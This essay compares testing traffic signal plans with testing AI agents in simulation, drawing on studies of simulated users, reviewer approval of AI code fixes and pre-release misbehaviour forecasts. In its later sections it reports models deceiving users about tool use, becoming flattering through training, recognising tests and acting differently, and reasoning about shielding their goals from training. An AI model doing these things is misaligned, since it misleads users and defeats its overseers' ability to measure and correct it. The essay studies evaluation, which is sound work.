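A city can't test signal plans as often as roboticists can test controllers. The bicycle robot's developers recorded 79 runs on a trail in four days, while 79 weekday morning peaks would take almost 16 weeks. Some roboticists also finish the search on the real machine. Jakobi and colleagues describe work by Stefano Nolfi and others in which Khepera controllers transferred badly from simulation but became reliable after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. If a city tested one plan each weekday morning, three generations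 of 25 plans would take 15 weeks, and many of those plans would be worse than the one it already had. Technicians do something similar on a much smaller scale when they adjust a new plan by hand, and they can choose changes that are unlikely to cause a jam.

Robot trials are also easier to compare with one another than street trials of signal plans. A researcher can put the robot back at the starting line, and its weight and motors stay nearly the same between trials, apart from gradual wear and a draining battery. Drivers may take weeks to adjust to a new plan, so if researchers predict which plans will transfer from only two days of data on each, the prediction could be out of date by the time traffic has settled.

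## AI models trained in simulated tasks: what carries over from traffic signals and what does not

Developers of AI agents can repeat a trial far more often than roboticists can, because they can run thousands of copies of a task at once. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a code editor or a shop's order database. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning in artificial environments that imitate people's requests and reactions, then release them to real people. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much changes once agents are released.

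### How developers build the artificial tasks

The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 in simulated workspaces where it attempted assigned tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baseten, which sells access to the model, describes one kind of task. The model gets the computers, storage and documents that a human engineer would have, and must find what slows down a machine-learning system and fix it without making the results wrong. Other AI agents generate these environments from patterns in real work.

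A coding environment can be more faithful than any traffic model, because it can run the real software. Its errors are more likely to come from the choice of tasks and the scoring. Customer service is harder to simulate. In a widely used test called τ-bench, one language model plays a customer from written instructions, the agent tries to help, and a program then checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the expected state. The simulated customer corresponds to the drivers in a traffic simulator, and the database check corresponds to the delay score.

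### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in three groups, and each group worked through the same 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also had 31 language models play the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent.

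That top figure is the highest of many, so luck probably raised it. If a simulator played each task once, its success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Most of the general-purpose simulators scored above the human figure, which is stronger evidence than the top figure alone, though all these comparisons share the human figure's error of about 2 points.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. People also complained more. A person might open with "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to ask for the order number, while a simulator tended to supply everything at once. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the participants, some features improved, but its overall similarity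 to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Traffic engineers face the same difficulty when a change that corrects a simulator's queues makes its travel times less accurate.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shop tasks. They first ran tasks five times each with a simulated customer, then selected three at each possible success rate, from none out of five to five out of five, so the simulated average was 50 percent by design. The average with American participants was 45.2 percent, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people, while those that had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation succeeded 39.0 percent with people.

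Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how they were selected. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task will fail five times in a row about one time in three, so on tasks chosen for five failures it will tend to do better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer. This is the optimiser's curse in reverse, and rerunning the chosen tasks in simulation would have shown the size of the effect.

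The agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks also depended on which of four models simulated the customer, ranging from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 percent) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 percent), and the simulation was less accurate for the first group. An average success rate doesn't show these differences between groups, much as travel time on a main road doesn't show delay on the side streets.

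### Automatic scores and usable work

Even when people play the customers, the automatic score may not measure what people want. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes, and 33 percent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing from a pass about whether the customer was satisfied. The participants weren't always right either, since someone playing a customer might be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

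Coding offers a clearer comparison because expert reviewers already decide which changes enter a project. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that counts an AI-written fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 fixes by five models from 2024 and 2025. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) The maintainers didn't know which fixes came from AI.

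The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without it.

Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found on 18 real tasks that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes. In the 2026 study the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the 24 points measure their first drafts. A human programmer would normally revise a fix after review, much as technicians fine-tune a new timing plan. More recent models may also do better.

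The score's error varied between models. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study. A test that ignores code quality therefore gives GPT-5 an advantage it would lose if reviewers judged the code, and uneven errors like this can rank two models in the wrong order.

### Forecasts of misbehaviour before release

OpenAI researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes, much as the Chicago researchers did for signals. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers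 applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the forecasting software after the release. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the older tests were right 54 percent of the time. The older tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

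Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence that the simulation can predict changes, because a forecast of no change would also correlate well if some kinds of misbehaviour are always much rarer than others. For GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change did about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was more accurate for 8. Like CORSIM in Chicago, it was more useful for large changes than for small ones.

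The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

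The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates. If it missed half of all deceptive replies, both numbers would be too low but would still match. The Chicago researchers, by contrast, had video of the street, which didn't depend on CORSIM.

### What carries over from traffic signals

Training exploits errors in the score, as evolutionary searches do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's ratings of earlier conversations, then had 530 of those people talk to the new models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the newly trained models, but these were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People reward those traits in a short test, though the traits may harm them over time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures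 make a trait more common. Developers could then correct the score instead of fixing each unwanted trait separately, much as Park and colleagues replaced CORSIM's delay figure with queue time.

A good fit to present data doesn't validate a new AI model or a new timing plan, partly because users adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 people ask each of two models for help with a routine email. Both models succeed 90 percent of the time, but model B's replies are often excellent, so most of its users then trust it with a difficult email.

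| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Success on second requests | 83% | 72% |
| Average over both rounds | 87% | 81% |

Model B is at least as good as model A on every kind of email, and it would score higher in a test that gives both models the same requests. Yet model A would score higher in a live trial that counts successes. The live trial is misleading here because its score doesn't account for the harder work that B's users now attempt. A retimed road that attracts traffic can look worse for the same reason. A developer who trained for the live-trial score could also raise it by steering users towards easy requests.

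Developers, too, need to hold back data for testing. Zhou and colleagues didn't use their human conversations to train simulators, and they recommend improving a simulator with one set of conversations and testing it on another. A company that starts to release models on simulated tests alone will stop learning whether those tests predict live results. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends still running live trials on a random share of the changes that pass the simulated tests. A city could do the same with a few of its retimed corridors each year.

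A simulator can rank AI models correctly even when it predicts individual judgements poorly, but not reliably. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. The simulated users put the four kinds of model in roughly the right order overall, though ranking only four is an easy test, and they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements did. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle emotional conversations, compared rankings from two simulators with one from people. The simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. Agreement between the two simulators therefore overstated how well either would predict people's choices, and testing a timing plan in a second traffic model has the same weakness.

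Live experiments with the programming assistant GitHub Copilot gave less encouraging results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares many offline scores with outcomes among real users. Some scores were related to those outcomes, but one score's relationship reversed between two phases of the project. The study does not report finding an offline score that ranks models correctly.

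### Models that recognise a test

A fixed-time plan runs the same greens whether the cars are real or simulated, but a language model may pick up signs that its environment is artificial. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

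A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that ability. Williams and colleagues measured both this ability and what GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning without being asked.

| Share of GPT-5.2 conversations | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how someone oversees or scores it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
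| The model reasons that it is in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. The developer would measure 0.1 percent, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that treats everything as simulated may run a destructive command it would avoid in a real task.

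Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they did not say so. Both findings can be true, since a model might change its behaviour in tests of deception but have no reason to do so in a test of arithmetic.

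Unlike a signal timing plan, some AI models can reason about how training will change them and may act to protect their goals. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons that an action it takes now could be reinforced and become more common in future models. The researchers, from Apollo Research, hadn't tried to provoke this, and the tasks didn't mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

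Developers can respond by building tests from real usage. When Williams and colleagues started from real conversations, all three rates in the table came within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, which is the easiest case. A newer model might detect that the earlier replies aren't its own. Tests built from old conversations also contain only what people asked the old model to do, just as traffic counts describe only the traffic under the old plan.

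### Open-ended actions

An engineer can list everything a timing plan can do, and the equipment at a signal enforces minimum green times and prevents conflicting movements from getting a green at the same time. A bad plan can still cause long queues, but only through actions on that list. An AI agent's session may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, send messages or run programs, and there are too many possible sequences to list in advance.

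Developers can limit the agent's tools instead. If a customer-service agent's software blocks refunds above $50, the agent can't issue a larger one, whatever its reasoning. This resembles the rules that restricted the learned speed limits on Interstate 24, and it has the same weakness, because a series of permitted actions can still do harm, such as twenty $50 refunds that add up to $1,000. Tight limits also make an agent less useful.

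Open-ended actions also make the simulator harder to build. An unreleased agent can't safely practise on live systems, so the replies from its tools have to be simulated. Williams and colleagues used another language model for this, with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance. This is a good result, but it covers only one company's coding work, where the simulator could refer to the complete code.

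### Harm too rare to sample

Every car at a signal contributes to the average delay, so a trial can produce a usable estimate within days or weeks. Some harmful acts by an AI model might occur once in millions of conversations. If the probability is p per conversation, the chance of seeing no case in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives:

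Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a developer who checks 1 million conversations and finds no case can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3 in a million. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 cases a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would have about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure, and a 95 percent chance would require a sample of 30 million.

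The rule also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. If the model behaves differently in tests than in real use, the limit applies only to its behavior in tests.

Developers can reduce the number of tests needed by sampling the situations where a failure is possible. Suppose a failure can occur only when an agent has an administrator's password, and agents have one in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. If 30,000 tests with a password produce no failure, the failure rate in such conversations is at most about 1 in 10,000, and the overall rate is at most about 1 in 10 million. Establishing the same limit by sampling from all conversations would take 30 million tests. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future work. It requires knowing where failures can happen, and a new model with new tools may fail in other situations.

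Traffic engineers have the same problem with crashes. A 20-day trial without a crash rules out only rates above 3 ÷ 20 a day, or about 55 a year, which is too high a limit to be useful for judging safety. But a new timing plan usually keeps the same phases and safety intervals as the old one, so years of crash records at the intersection remain relevant, while a new AI model may have no comparable record.

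### No traffic count for intentions

Two people counting the same cars may differ by 10 percent, but they agree on what a car is and can check the video. Researchers have no agreed way to measure what an AI model is trying to do. They can study its actions, its written reasoning or the activity inside its network, but each can mislead. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception often depends on the model's intent showing in its reasoning, and it may show less clearly in future models. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

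A traffic engineer needs to know how large a gap drivers leave, but not why they leave it. With an AI model, the reasons behind the behaviour matter too, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is to pass its tests could give identical answers in every test, then differ when the second one's input suggests that nobody is checking. More behavioural data of the same kind can't distinguish the two models, just as counts and saturation flows under the old plan couldn't distinguish the two standstill gaps in the calibration example.

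Researchers can test their methods on models after deliberately training certain tendencies into them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting activity inside the network, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They could check the result against a known answer because they had created the tendency themselves. It is harder to establish whether this method works on a tendency that arose by itself, and outsiders usually can't try it because they lack access to the network.

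### Where traffic is the harder case

In live trials, AI developers have an advantage over cities because they can run two versions at the same time, while a street can run only one signal plan. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a change to 5 to 10 percent of users first, watching for 24 to 48 hours and undoing it at once if results get worse. Because both versions run at the same time, the weather, the season and the news affect them equally.

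Developers of a busy AI service can test a new version on users much faster than engineers can test a signal plan on the street. A developer needs about 2,300 independent conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 64 to 60 percent. A service with 100,000 conversations a day could collect them in half a day by giving the new version to 5 percent of users. In the earlier calculation, engineers needed about 18 days under each signal plan to detect a 5 percent change in travel time.

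Developers who don't run both versions at the same time lose this advantage. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an interviewing agent whose quality scores made their largest jump seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live system. The update might have had a delayed effect, someone might have made an unrecorded change, or a different group of people might have started using the system. It is impossible to tell which from the records, and a city with only before-and-after data has the same problem.

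Short trials of traffic signals and AI models can both miss slow adaptation. Drivers may not have changed their routes yet, and users may need weeks to discover what a better model can do because they learned not to ask for things the old one couldn't do. A developer can measure this adaptation by keeping a random group of users on the old model for months and comparing what the two groups attempt. A city can't split drivers this way, because everyone who passes through the intersection gets the same light.
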